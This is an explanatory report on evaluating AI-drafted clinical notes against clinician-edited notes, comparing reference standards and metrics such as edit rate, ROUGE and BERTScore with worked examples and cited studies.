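# Using clinician-edited notes as the reference standard for AI-written clinical notes

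## Drafts, edited notes and reference notes

A clinical note is a written record of what a patient reported during a contact with a clinician, what the clinician found, and what should happen next. Other clinicians rely on it to treat the patient, and insurers rely on it to pay claims. AI systems now write the first version of many notes, which a clinician then changes where necessary and signs. This report calls the AI system's version the *draft* and the clinician's revised version the *edited note*. Many evaluations score the draft by how closely it matches the edited note, on the reasoning that an expert has shown what the draft should have been. How far that reasoning holds depends on how the draft and the edited note are produced.

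### How a draft comes about

Draft notes of clinic visits usually come from an *ambient scribe*, software that records the conversation and turns it into a note without anyone dictating. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the process as a pipeline. A microphone, often in the clinician's phone, captures the sound, and the device digitizes it. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript and assigns each stretch of talk to a speaker. A language model then writes the note from the transcript, following formatting instructions.

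Each stage works only on the output of the stage before, which explains many of the errors. A rash that the doctor saw but did not mention aloud never enters the pipeline. If the software credits a sentence to the wrong speaker, the doctor's question about a symptom can end up in the note as the patient's complaint. The language model can also record a denied symptom as present, or add details that nobody gave to complete a familiar clinical picture. The text reads smoothly even when it is wrong, and Kuhn suspects that this discourages close checking. Most scribes also have no direct access to the patient's chart (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*), so the software cannot check a name against the hospital's records.

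A hospital stay has no single conversation to record, so the system summarises the patient's existing medical record. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, studied such a tool at a Dutch academic hospital. It gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the patient's demographic data, the list of medical problems, coded events and the clinical notes in date order. The model received laboratory values and scan findings only where a note mentioned them. It wrote the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

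In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier tool at New York University that summarised notes in stages because its models could take in only a limited amount of text. One model summarised each longer note. Another merged each day's summaries and then listed what had changed since the day before. The tool based its draft on those lists, and this repeated summarising frequently led to errors in the order of events.

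Whatever the system had to write from is the *source*: the audio or transcript for a visit, the earlier record for a hospital stay.

### What the sections hold

Scribes commonly produce four sections. The *history of present illness* records the patient's account of the problem, such as when the pain began and what makes it worse. The *physical examination* records what the clinician saw, heard and felt that day, and *results* lists laboratory tests and imaging. The *assessment and plan* gives the clinician's diagnosis or working impression and the next steps.

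The boundaries between sections of a note vary from one hospital to another. One note may list past illnesses under their own heading while another includes them in the history, so a heading-by-heading comparison could count a fact as missing when it is only under a different heading. Because of this variation, Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) merged the finer headings into four broad divisions in *ACI-BENCH*, a public collection of 207 role-played visits for testing note-writing systems.

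A recording also provides better material for some sections of a note than for others. The history is mostly spoken, but an examination is largely silent unless the clinician narrates it, and the reasoning behind a plan may never be said aloud. The evidence on editing is uneven too. Of the 314 draft sections that Guo and colleagues examined at the University of California, Irvine, 149 were histories and 135 were assessments and plans, but only 18 were examinations and 12 were sets of results, so the study provides little evidence on how clinicians edit drafted examinations.

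### From draft to signature

In *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation*, clinicians recorded the visit on their own phones after the family agreed. They then opened the health record and the vendor's web portal, and reviewed and edited the drafted note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft that arrived in four sections at Stanford's emergency department. The sections appeared within minutes of the end of a recording, and physicians could embed them in their usual templates alongside other documentation tools. At Irvine, clinicians could insert some sections and leave others out.

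A signed note can contain template text or dictation that was never part of any draft, so Guo and colleagues compared drafts and signed notes section by section. A section that the clinician declines to insert has no edited version, so some of the worst drafts may be missing from the data.

The process ends with the clinician's signature. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the public insurance programme for older people in the United States, describe a handwritten signature in *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". A clinician authenticates a scribe's entry by signing it. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that the July 2025 version of the rules also requires a clinician's signature on records that AI has transcribed. Stanford's template included a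 statement that the clinician had reviewed the text. These measures establish who is responsible for the note, but not how carefully anyone read it, and some clinicians sign drafts unchanged.

### Four editors of one draft

An invented example shows how much can hide behind the words "edited note". Suppose that a scribe produces this draft of 15 words:

> Patient denies chest pain. Continue metformin 500 mg twice daily. Knee pain due to osteoarthritis.

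The draft has two errors. In the actual visit, the patient reported chest pain, and the dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, was 1000 mg. Four clinicians each receive this draft.

- **Editor A** corrects both errors: "Patient reports chest pain. Continue metformin 1000 mg twice daily. Knee pain due to osteoarthritis."
- **Editor B** only abbreviates: "Pt denies CP. Cont metformin 500 mg BID. Knee pain due to OA." (BID means twice daily.)
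- **Editor C** leaves the draft as it stands and adds "HbA1c 8.1% today." This is a blood test of average sugar levels over recent months, and nobody mentioned the result during the visit.
- **Editor D** signs the draft unread.

All four notes carry a clinician's signature, and three of them still deny the chest pain.

### Reference standard and ground truth

Researchers need a benchmark to score a draft against. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) calls the benchmark for a model's performance the *reference standard* and advises against "ground truth". Meteorologists use that phrase for what an observer sees on the ground, as opposed to what a remote sensor picks up, and it suggests that someone knows the absolute truth. In medicine the "truth" is often an expert's label, and the expert may be unsure or mistaken. *Scope and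 challenges of machine learning-based diagnosis and prognosis in clinical dentistry* similarly distinguishes a reference standard, which is the best method available, from a gold standard, which would be free of error.

With clinical notes, the problem is more than occasional mistakes by experts. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) asked five general practitioners to mark errors in notes on 57 mock consultations. The researchers did not tell them that one note in every set of five was written by the doctor who had held the consultation. The evaluators found on average 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in the doctors' own notes.

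A senior clinician then rechecked two of those notes. One contained real errors, including a confused account of which relatives had been ill. In the other, the supposed errors were conditions that the doctor had inferred but the patient had never stated, and the senior clinician saw nothing wrong with the note. Moramarco and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the task has a single ground truth.

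That seems right for the note as a whole, since two competent doctors will choose different details and phrase them differently, but it doesn't hold for every statement in the note. In the invented visit, the dose was 1000 mg, so a note that gives it as 500 mg is wrong regardless of style.

A reference standard therefore needs a justification that fits its use, which *TRIAGE*, a work on reporting and assessing clinical AI models, also requires. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI detection of infection at the roots of teeth, identifies a gap in the usual reporting guidelines, which have researchers describe the reference standard but not state whether it is independent of the test under study. An edited note is not independent in this sense, because the clinician starts from the AI draft.

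### What a draft can be judged against

Evaluators have four main options. When they choose a text for the purpose, that text is the *reference note*.

| Judged against | What the evaluator needs | What a poor result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Edited note | A clinician who revises the draft | An error in the draft, new information, or a matter of taste |
| Independent note | A clinician who documents the same encounter without seeing the draft | An error in the draft, or another doctor's selection and wording |
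| Source | The recording, transcript or record, and someone to check the draft against it | A statement without support, or a relevant fact left out |
| Expert ratings | Reviewers and a scoring scale | A weakness that the score alone does not locate |

Moramarco and colleagues combined elements of all four. Each practitioner listened to the consultation and took notes, corrected the five notes in a track-changes window with the audio available, and then counted incorrect statements and omissions. This took each evaluator about 30 hours, which is too long for most evaluations.

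Editing for a study also differs from editing in a clinic. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which the evaluator revises the text until it is satisfactory or free of critical errors, and the amount of change becomes the score. Clinicians editing notes between patients have no instruction to revise to that standard.

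Independent notes avoid the influence of the draft, but clinicians write tersely and leave things out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that comparing AI notes with theirs confuses system failures with ordinary differences between the conversation and what the doctor chose to write down. A doctor who had never seen the invented draft might have written "Reports CP. Metformin 1 g BID. OA knee." This note is correct, but it shares only three of its eight words with Editor A's equally correct version.

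Checking notes against the source tests their factual accuracy more directly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and had AI models check each suspected error against the full transcript. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one confirmed failure. Some notes described a physical examination when the consultation had taken place by telephone.

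But the count depended heavily on the instructions given to the reviewing models. The same model, given the same evidence, confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Such a check is also limited by the source it uses. If that source is only the recording, Editor C's blood test would count as unsupported even if the laboratory had reported exactly that figure.

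Ratings add clinicians' judgement of the whole note. Mehri and colleagues had clinicians score 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by an AI system and one by a physician, without telling them which was which. The median total scores were the same, at 14 out of 15, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%.

Agreement between reviewers was high in that study, but it is not always high. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which pairs of ratings on the PDQI-9, a widely used quality scale, correlated at only 0.07.

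### Monitoring one system and benchmarking several

Hospitals and researchers use edited notes in two different ways. One is *monitoring*, in which a hospital follows a deployed system over time by comparing each draft with its edited version. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) observe that routine work produces these pairs as a by-product, and they mention earlier research that used the distance between the two texts as a coarse way to track clinically meaningful edits. If clinicians suddenly change far more after a software update, someone should look into it. The edited notes do not have to be completely correct for this purpose, as long as editing habits stay roughly stable.

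Guo and colleagues warn that clinicians may edit differently as they gain experience with the tool. The mix of patients can also change. At Stanford, physicians used an AI scribe in 18.2% of the 10,344 encounters that Preiksaitis and colleagues analysed, and those patients were younger and less acutely ill than the others. Edits in such a setting come only from visits where physicians chose to use the scribe, so wider use could change the editing figures even if the software stayed the same.

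*Benchmarking* compares several systems to find out which writes better notes. The systems have to document the same encounters. Comparing how much clinicians edit at two hospitals with different AI scribes is not enough, because the patients and clinicians differ too. If the evaluator scores the notes by text similarity, each encounter also needs one reference note that is used for all the systems.

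*ACI-BENCH* provides a reference note for each visit, and it is itself a kind of edited note. An automatic system generated the text, and medical experts checked and rewrote it. Four annotators then marked many of the passages that had no basis in the conversation, such as invented vital signs, so that Yim and colleagues could remove them. Notes in a clinic receive far less checking and editing than this.

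A benchmark that uses notes from routine care as its reference can score an accurate note below an inaccurate one. Suppose a second scribe had documented the invented visit correctly, with the chest pain present and the dose at 1000 mg, and the evaluator used Editor D's signed note as the reference. The second scribe would lose marks for both facts, while the first scribe's draft would match the reference word for word.

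## Why a clinician's edited note can serve as the reference

Editor D's note is a bad reference because Editor D never read the draft. An edited note is a good reference when the editor works like Editor A, who corrected the two errors and left everything else alone. The result is a correct note that differs from the draft only where the draft was wrong, which a doctor writing from scratch would almost never produce.

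### The nearest acceptable note

Any visit has many acceptable notes, so a score that measures how far a draft is from a note written independently reflects both the draft's faults and ordinary variation between doctors, and it can't separate the two.

A careful editor removes most of the variation. Wherever the draft's wording, order and level of detail are acceptable, the editor keeps them, and the result is the acceptable note that lies closest to this particular draft:

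> distance(draft, ideal edited note) = the smallest distance(draft, *N*) over all acceptable notes *N*

When the reference is the clinician's edited note, a faultless draft scores a distance of zero because the editor has nothing to change. The ideal edited note is the acceptable note closest to the draft, so an acceptable note written independently can't be closer and will usually be further away. Comparing drafts with independent notes therefore tends to make them look worse than they are.

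Real editors sometimes change too much and sometimes too little. Rewriting sound sentences makes the distance between the draft and the signed note too large, while overlooking errors makes it too small, because the errors remain in both. Over a few hundred notes, these two failings can offset each other and give a reasonable-looking average, even if many of the individual distances are wrong.

### Weather forecasts and translations

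The idea of judging a draft by the corrections people make to it is older than AI scribes. In the early 2000s a British company used software to draft marine weather forecasts for oil rigs, which its forecasters corrected before sending them to customers. Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021), in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*, list that project among the forerunners of their work on medical notes. The software's developers had assumed that forecasters would change only what was wrong or clumsy, which would make edits a more reliable measure of the drafts' quality than a comparison with forecasts that people had written themselves.

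The assumption was only partly true. Many edits fixed faults, such as the software's overuse of "then". But three forecasters habitually replaced "easing" with "decreasing", which means the same thing. Individual forecasters edited between 4% and 93% of the phrases in their drafts. The developers concluded that edits gave a good estimate of how much work the software left for people, but were a poor guide to exactly what was wrong with it.

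Machine translation offers stronger evidence. A sentence usually has many correct translations, so an evaluator who compares a system's output with only one of them can penalize an acceptable translation. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which the human translation begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week", while the system's version begins "This week the Saudis denied" and later omits "American" before "New York Times". Most readers would accept the system's version, but turning it into the human one takes four edits for 13 words, an edit rate of 31%.

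Their remedy was to have a person edit the system's output until it was fluent and had the right meaning, and then count the edits between the output and that corrected version. They describe the goal as finding the "closest possible reference". They tested this on 100 Arabic sentences that two systems had translated into English. Four English speakers who knew no Arabic corrected the output, relying on four existing human translations for the meaning.

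Snover and colleagues found an average edit rate of 49.6% when they compared each output with the closest of the four existing translations, and 33.5% when they used the corrected version. Word substitutions fell the most, presumably because the editors accepted synonyms. The rate based on corrected versions also agreed better with separate human ratings of quality. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.54 for the four existing translations together and 0.39 for a single one. The single-translation case is closest to medicine, where evaluators often don't have even one independent note.

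But Snover and colleagues coached those editors to change as little as possible, and the editing software displayed the number of edits. The researchers expected that without this encouragement, editors would do whatever was easiest, such as copying one of the existing translations, and that this would sharply raise the edit rate.

Other annotators also checked the corrected sentences without seeing the system's output. They changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small errors such as a wrong tense. This raised the edit rate, because the first editors had tended to leave the system's mistakes uncorrected. If coached editors who spent three to seven minutes on each sentence favoured the system's wording, a doctor with a full clinic is likely to do so too.

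Ten years later, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* that the original test had been narrow. It covered one language pair and two systems, one among the best available and the other among the weakest, and such a contrast can exaggerate a correlation. They repeated the test with output from 131 systems in nine language pairs. Their editors received no coaching, only a written instruction to make as few changes as possible.

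In every language pair, the edit rate correlated more strongly with human ratings when it was measured against the edited versions (0.54 to 0.78) than against ordinary human translations (0.04 to 0.51). This is the best evidence for the nearest-text argument in any field, but the raters and the editors both took the meaning from the same human translation, so a mistake in that translation would have misled both groups in the same way.

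Even so, Graham and colleagues recommend direct human ratings over edit rates for judging software that predicts translation quality, because the two methods ranked the competing programs differently. They averaged at least 15 ratings for each translation, and few hospitals could find 15 doctors to rate one note.

### What the clinic adds

Moramarco and colleagues, in their 2021 study, suggest a reason why editing had never become a common way to evaluate summaries. To correct a summary of a long document, an editor first has to read the document, which takes up much of the time the summary was supposed to save. But a doctor who has just held the consultation already knows what the note should contain.

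Unlike a hired annotator, that doctor is also answerable for the record, and so has an added reason to correct errors. Collecting the edits takes almost no extra work, because the doctor has to review the draft anyway. Jeong and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI scribe company Abridge, value these edits because they show the gap between what the model wrote and what a clinician would accept.

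The first trial on medical notes, in 2021, was very small. Three doctors listened to recordings of mock consultations and wrote their own note for each. They then edited three other notes per consultation, two written by AI models and one by the doctor who had held the consultation. The researchers timed 24 edits, and 22 of them took less time than the same doctor had needed to write a note from scratch.

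The doctors had very different ideas of what needed editing. On one draft, the first doctor spent 38 seconds and fixed only substantial problems, while the second spent two and a half minutes and revised extensively. The third became so frustrated with a draft of another consultation that they deleted it and pasted in the note they had written themselves. The result is recorded as an edited note, but it was written independently, so its distance from the draft also reflects all of that doctor's habits of style and selection. A hospital that stores only drafts and signed notes could easily mistake such a replacement for very heavy editing.

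In the larger 2022 study, which involved five general practitioners, Moramarco and colleagues scored the drafts against three references: the edited note, the note by the doctor who had held the consultation, and the notes each practitioner had jotted down while listening. They then checked how well the scores predicted how long editing took. One of the measures was BERTScore, which uses a language model to match each piece of a word in one text to its closest counterpart in the other. Another counted changed characters.

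| Reference | BERTScore: correlation with editing time | Changed characters: correlation with editing time |
|---|---|---|
| Edited note | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Consulting doctor's note | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Practitioner's own jottings | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Editing time rose with a note's distance from the edited version. It also rose with the number of incorrect statements and omissions that the practitioners marked, with a correlation of 0.83.

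This resembles the result from translation, but it is weaker evidence. The same person's edits both created the reference and took up the time, so a needless change increases both the draft's measured difference from the reference and the editing time. In the translation studies, the quality ratings came from people who had not done the editing. Moramarco and colleagues themselves attribute the high figures to the edited note being a reworked version of the draft, which suits measures that depend heavily on surface wording. The comparison with the jottings was also unfair, because the practitioners wrote them as lists of key points, not as finished notes.

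### Five premises

For the distance between a draft and its edited note to measure the draft's faults, five things have to hold:

1. The editor knows what is true of the patient and the visit.
2. The editor reads the whole draft.
3. The editor changes what is wrong and leaves what is right.
4. The editor makes each change because the draft was at fault.
5. The measured distance tracks clinical importance.

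The only clear advantage of editing in routine care over editing in a study is that the editor knows the visit firsthand. The treating clinician saw the rash or examined the knee, whereas a study editor usually has only a recording. This advantage shrinks if the clinician edits the draft hours later, after seeing a dozen other patients, because a study editor can replay the audio.

Studies do much better than routine practice at making people read the draft. The practitioners in the 2022 study were paid for their time, trained on a practice note and had to list each note's errors after editing it, which is hard to do without reading it. Clinicians editing notes between appointments aren't asked to do this. In 2021, Moramarco and colleagues warned that time pressure or unwarranted trust in the software could keep doctors from reviewing drafts properly. One of their three doctors also worried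 that editing, though quicker, takes more mental effort than writing, because the doctor has to understand and judge someone else's text.

Unnecessary edits are also easier to limit in a study, because the researcher can tell editors to change as little as possible. A clinician at work has no reason to preserve a draft's phrasing and may reorganise a sound assessment into bullet points out of habit. Jeong and colleagues call a change that reflects one clinician's preferred style or layout a *personal edit*. The instruction would discourage personal edits, but editors could still disagree about which details a note needs. The practitioners in the 2022 study agreed less about omissions than about incorrect statements.

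A study can give the editor exactly the material that the system had, so that the system could have included any fact the editor adds from it. In a clinic, the editor may also learn facts from new test results or calls from colleagues. A change to clinical content that relies on information outside the source is an *ungrounded edit*, whether or not it is true. Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the edited notes in one company's data contain at least one. Editor C's blood test was an ungrounded edit. It improved the note but made the draft look worse, although the scribe could not have known the result.

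Capturing the clinical importance of edits, by contrast, depends more on the measure than on the editing. Editor A changed two words and corrected a missed symptom and a halved dose. Editor B changed or removed seven words and corrected nothing, so a plain count of edits puts Editor B's version much further from the draft. Better working conditions for the editors would not change that. Someone has to grade the changes, as the practitioners in the 2022 study did when they marked an error as critical if it could lead to legal liability.

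### How good is an expert's own note?

Many evaluators would rather use a note that an expert writes from scratch as the gold standard. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) tested the quality of such notes in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, using 97 recorded outpatient visits in general medicine, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, orthopaedics and cardiology. For each visit, the commercial scribe Suki produced an "ambient" note and a specialist wrote a "gold" note. The specialists had not attended the visits and worked from the recording and transcript, so that they and the software had the same information.

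Two reviewers from the relevant specialty then rated both notes without knowing their sources, and they could consult the recording and transcript. They scored ten qualities from 1 to 5 using a modified PDQI-9. They also recorded which note they preferred and whether any inaccuracy was a *hallucination*, meaning invented content.

| | Gold notes | Ambient notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.25 | 4.20 |
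| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Hallucination found | 20% | 31% |
| Preferred overall | 39% | 47% |

The reviewers liked both notes equally in the remaining 14% of comparisons. The gold notes were slightly more accurate and much more concise, but reviewers found invented content in a fifth of them. It is not clear why a specialist's note would contain any. Some cases may be slips, and others may be reasonable inferences that the patient never stated, like those the senior clinician accepted in the 2022 study of mock consultations.

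Either way, a gold note is a risky reference. A draft would lose marks for correctly omitting a detail invented in the gold note, or for recording a relevant symptom that the specialist left out. The ratings for thoroughness suggest that specialists often leave things out.

The choice of specialist matters as well, because one person wrote all the gold notes in each field. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the gold notes averaged 4.75 out of 5, and one reviewer preferred them in 88% of cases. In cardiology, one reviewer preferred the ambient note in 70% of cases. Palm and colleagues can't tell whether these differences come from the specialty or from the skill of a single author. An evaluator who hires one expert to write references will have the same problem.

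The study has other limits. Four of its five authors list an affiliation with Suki. The researchers used only recordings that contained no identifying information, which left 126 eligible visits out of the 930 they screened. Palm and colleagues also acknowledge that the treating physician, if asked for an ideal note and free of time pressure, would probably write a considerably better one than their gold authors did. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against notes by outside experts than against careful independent notes by the treating clinician.

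They also don't show that edited notes are better, because nobody edited the ambient notes. Whether editing would make them better depends on how closely editors read the drafts, 31% of which contained a hallucination. To match the 20% found in the gold notes, editors would have to remove all the invented content from more than a third of the affected drafts without adding any of their own.

### The references in ACI-BENCH

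*ACI-BENCH* doesn't avoid this choice, because the reference notes it supplies for each visit are edited notes too. Employees of Nuance, which sells dictation and note-writing software, had created the visits for marketing demonstrations. Yim and colleagues report that the original notes were written quickly and with little review.

Annotators removed unsupported text from the notes and corrected inconsistent values. Medically trained staff then reviewed every symptom, test, diagnosis and treatment for plausibility, and the team dropped visits with serious medical errors.

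Some unsupported details were left in on purpose because deleting them would have damaged the note. For example, "diabetes type II" kept its "type II" even though the conversation mentioned only diabetes. A system that faithfully writes "diabetes" can score lower against that reference.

The larger problem is that the nearest-note argument applies only to the draft the experts edited. For every system that didn't write that draft, the reference is one acceptable note among many, and it probably favours systems with a similar style.

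Yim and colleagues' 2023 results fit this suspicion. They trained BART, a small language model, on other notes from the collection and compared it with GPT-4, which had no such training. The best version of BART scored higher on a measure of shared words (53.5 to 51.8), but GPT-4 scored higher on a measure of shared medical concepts (57.8 to 48.2). Yim and colleagues explain that BART had learned the collection's section headings and stock phrases.

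One suggestion is to write several references for each visit, with different content and layouts. An evaluator could then score each draft against the closest reference, as Snover and colleagues did with their four human translations. That would help, but probably not enough to replace editing. In their study, the edit rate against the closest of the four translations was still about 50% higher than the rate against the edited version.

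## How the distance between draft and edited note is measured

Before measuring the distance between a draft and its edited note, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a difference. Edit rate measures whether the same words appear in the same order. ROUGE counts the words and phrases the two texts share, and BERTScore gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. The four editors of the invented note show how much the choice of measure matters.

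### Edit rate

The *edit rate* is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited note, relative to the length of the edited note:

> edit rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / words in the edited note

To count the edits, software lines the two texts up word by word. This is the alignment for the first ten words of the draft, with changes in bold and a dash for each deleted word:

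| Draft | Patient | denies | chest | pain | Continue | metformin | 500 | mg | twice | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | Patient | **reports** | chest | pain | Continue | metformin | **1000** | mg | twice | daily |
| Editor B | **Pt** | denies | **CP** | **–** | **Cont** | metformin | 500 | mg | **BID** | **–** |

Editor A made two substitutions in a note of 15 words, so the edit rate is 2/15, or 13%. Editor B replaced four words, deleted two, and later shortened "osteoarthritis" to "OA", which makes seven edits in a note of 13 words, or 54%. Editor C added three words, giving 3/18, or 17%. Editor D changed nothing and scores 0%. All four editors received the same draft, but it looks best when measured against Editor D's note, even though only Editor A's note is right.

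Two texts can line up in many ways, and the software has to find the cheapest. It does this by solving smaller versions of the problem first. If D(i, j) is the fewest edits that turn the first *i* words of the draft into the first *j* words of the edited note, then D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

> D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a word from the draft
>
> D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a word from the edited note
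>
> D(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two words at these positions differ

The value for the two complete texts is the number of edits.

This method cannot count a move as one edit. If a clinician moved the five-word sentence about the knee to the top of the note, the software would count five deletions and five insertions. The edit rate would be 67%, even though the words are unchanged. Snover and colleagues' version, designed for translations, counts a moved block as a single edit, however long it is and however far it moves, so the same change would score 7%. Finding the best combination of moves would take far too much computation, so their program repeatedly picks whichever move saves the most edits. The program also treats punctuation marks as words and counts a wrong capital letter as an edit. The figures above exclude both.

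### The choice of denominator

Dividing by the length of the edited note makes a deletion score worse than an addition of the same length. Cutting the five-word knee sentence from the 15-word draft gives 5 edits for the 10 remaining words, or 50%. Adding a five-word sentence to the same draft instead gives 5 edits for 20 words, or 25%.

Snover and colleagues divided the number of edits by the average length of the existing human translations, because an annotator could otherwise lower the edit rate by keeping the corrected text long. Most clinics have no equivalent of those translations.

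Some vendors report the edit rate the other way round. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot at the University of California, Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied a "percentage retained" for each note:

> percentage retained = 1 − (word-level edits / words in the final note)

The metric's name is misleading. Editor C kept every word of the draft but would score only 83%, because the three added words count as edits. A clinician who cut a 300-word draft to 100 words would score minus 100%. Taylor and colleagues convert the score into a percentage changed, which they describe as the share of AI-generated words that physicians changed. The formula doesn't measure that share, because its numerator includes words physicians added and its denominator is the length of the final note.

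Other studies count characters instead of words. Small and colleagues divide the number of character edits by the length of the longer text, which keeps the result between 0% and 100%. By character count, correcting the metformin dose from 500 to 1000 takes two edits, while abbreviating "osteoarthritis" to "OA" takes 14.

*Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a study in primary care, also starts from character changes. It converts them to words by assuming six characters per word and divides by the minutes of recorded audio. The result measures correction work per minute of consultation, and it can't be converted into an edit rate without knowing how long the texts were.

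### ROUGE

ROUGE is a family of measures that researchers developed for automatic summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts the words that two texts have in common, wherever they appear. A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts once. With the draft as the text under test and the edited note as the reference:

> precision = shared words / words in the draft
>
> recall = shared words / words in the edited note
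>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words, so it is more sensitive to changes in phrasing. ROUGE-L instead uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Studies usually report all three as F1 scores, where 1 means no difference on that measure.

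| Editor | Edit rate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrects both errors | 13% | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| B: only abbreviates | 54% | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| C: adds a blood test | 17% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| D: changes nothing | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROUGE also puts Editor D first and Editor B last, but it reverses the order of A and C. A substitution leaves an unmatched word in both texts, which lowers both precision and recall, whereas an added word lowers only recall. Editor A's two substitutions therefore lower the ROUGE score more than Editor C's three additions. An evaluator would conclude that Editor C's draft had needed more work than Editor A's if they used edit rate, but the opposite if they used ROUGE.

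The measures differ even more when text is moved. If the knee sentence is moved to the top and nothing else changes, ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.00, ROUGE-2 is 0.93 and ROUGE-L is 0.67.

Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined into an F1 score. Precision falls when a clinician deletes something, because the draft contained words that the edited note lacks, and recall falls when a clinician adds something. An AI scribe that writes too much can have the same F1 score as one that leaves things out, although the two need different fixes.

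In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the scribe wrote 44,589 words for 248 notes. Doctors deleted 2,274 words and added 18,140, about eight for every one they removed. Roughly 95% of the scribe's words survived, which corresponds to very high precision. Recall was much lower, at about 70% or 78% depending on which total is used for the length of the final notes. The additions and deletions imply 60,455 words, but the study reports 54,140.

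### Reading too much into a ROUGE score

In *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model at a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. Therapists typed rough notes about a session, the model turned them into a structured draft, and the therapists had to review and edit it. For 64 pairs of drafts and edited notes, the average scores were 0.71 for ROUGE-1, 0.58 for ROUGE-2 and 0.63 for ROUGE-L.

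DiMaio and colleagues conclude that these scores are high and indicate light editing. They add that the somewhat lower ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores may mean that most edits changed word order and sentence structure.

The first conclusion is generous, because if a draft and its edited note are equally long, a ROUGE-1 score of 0.71 means that 29% of the words in each have no counterpart in the other. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so reordering can't explain why it is as low as 0.71. A lower ROUGE-2 score isn't evidence of reordering either, because replacing a single word breaks two pairs of adjacent words. Editor A moved nothing, but the score still dropped from 0.87 on ROUGE-1 to 0.71 on ROUGE-2.

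The study's fourth score, ROUGE-Lsum, gives better evidence of some reordering. It is calculated from common subsequences line by line, so moving a whole line does not lower it. It averaged 0.70, almost the same as ROUGE-1, while ROUGE-L, which penalizes such moves, was clearly lower. Therapists had complained that the model sometimes put information under the wrong heading, and moving those lines would produce this pattern.

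Ratings by four clinicians also fit this interpretation. Out of a maximum of 3, edited notes scored higher than unedited ones for clarity (2.66 against 2.50) and organization (2.49 against 2.33). The gains in completeness, concision and relevance were 0.06 or less.

Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) drew a much bolder conclusion from a lower score in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in the outpatient clinics of a hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast. They used Microsoft Word to compare 21 drafts with the final notes, counted the tracked changes by hand and entered the totals into the ROUGE-1 formula. The median F1 score was 0.58.

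Memon and colleagues interpret this number in three ways. They write that clinicians used 58% of AI-generated notes verbatim, that the score indicates strong performance compared with research on automatic summaries, and that clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs without modification. The last claim, which also appears in the abstract, can't be right. If clinicians had left 58% of the notes unchanged, more than half of the scores, and therefore the median, would have been 1.00.

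The comparison with other research is also misleading, because studies of automatic summaries usually score them against independently written texts, which tend to differ from the draft much more than an edited note does. In the invented example, Editor B changed or removed almost half the words, which gave a score of 0.57.

Counting by hand may have lowered the figure somewhat, since tracked changes can show a moved sentence as a deletion and an insertion. Memon and colleagues also found lower scores in specialties such as endocrinology, where clinicians rely heavily on the patient's earlier record, while the scribe's only input was the consultation.

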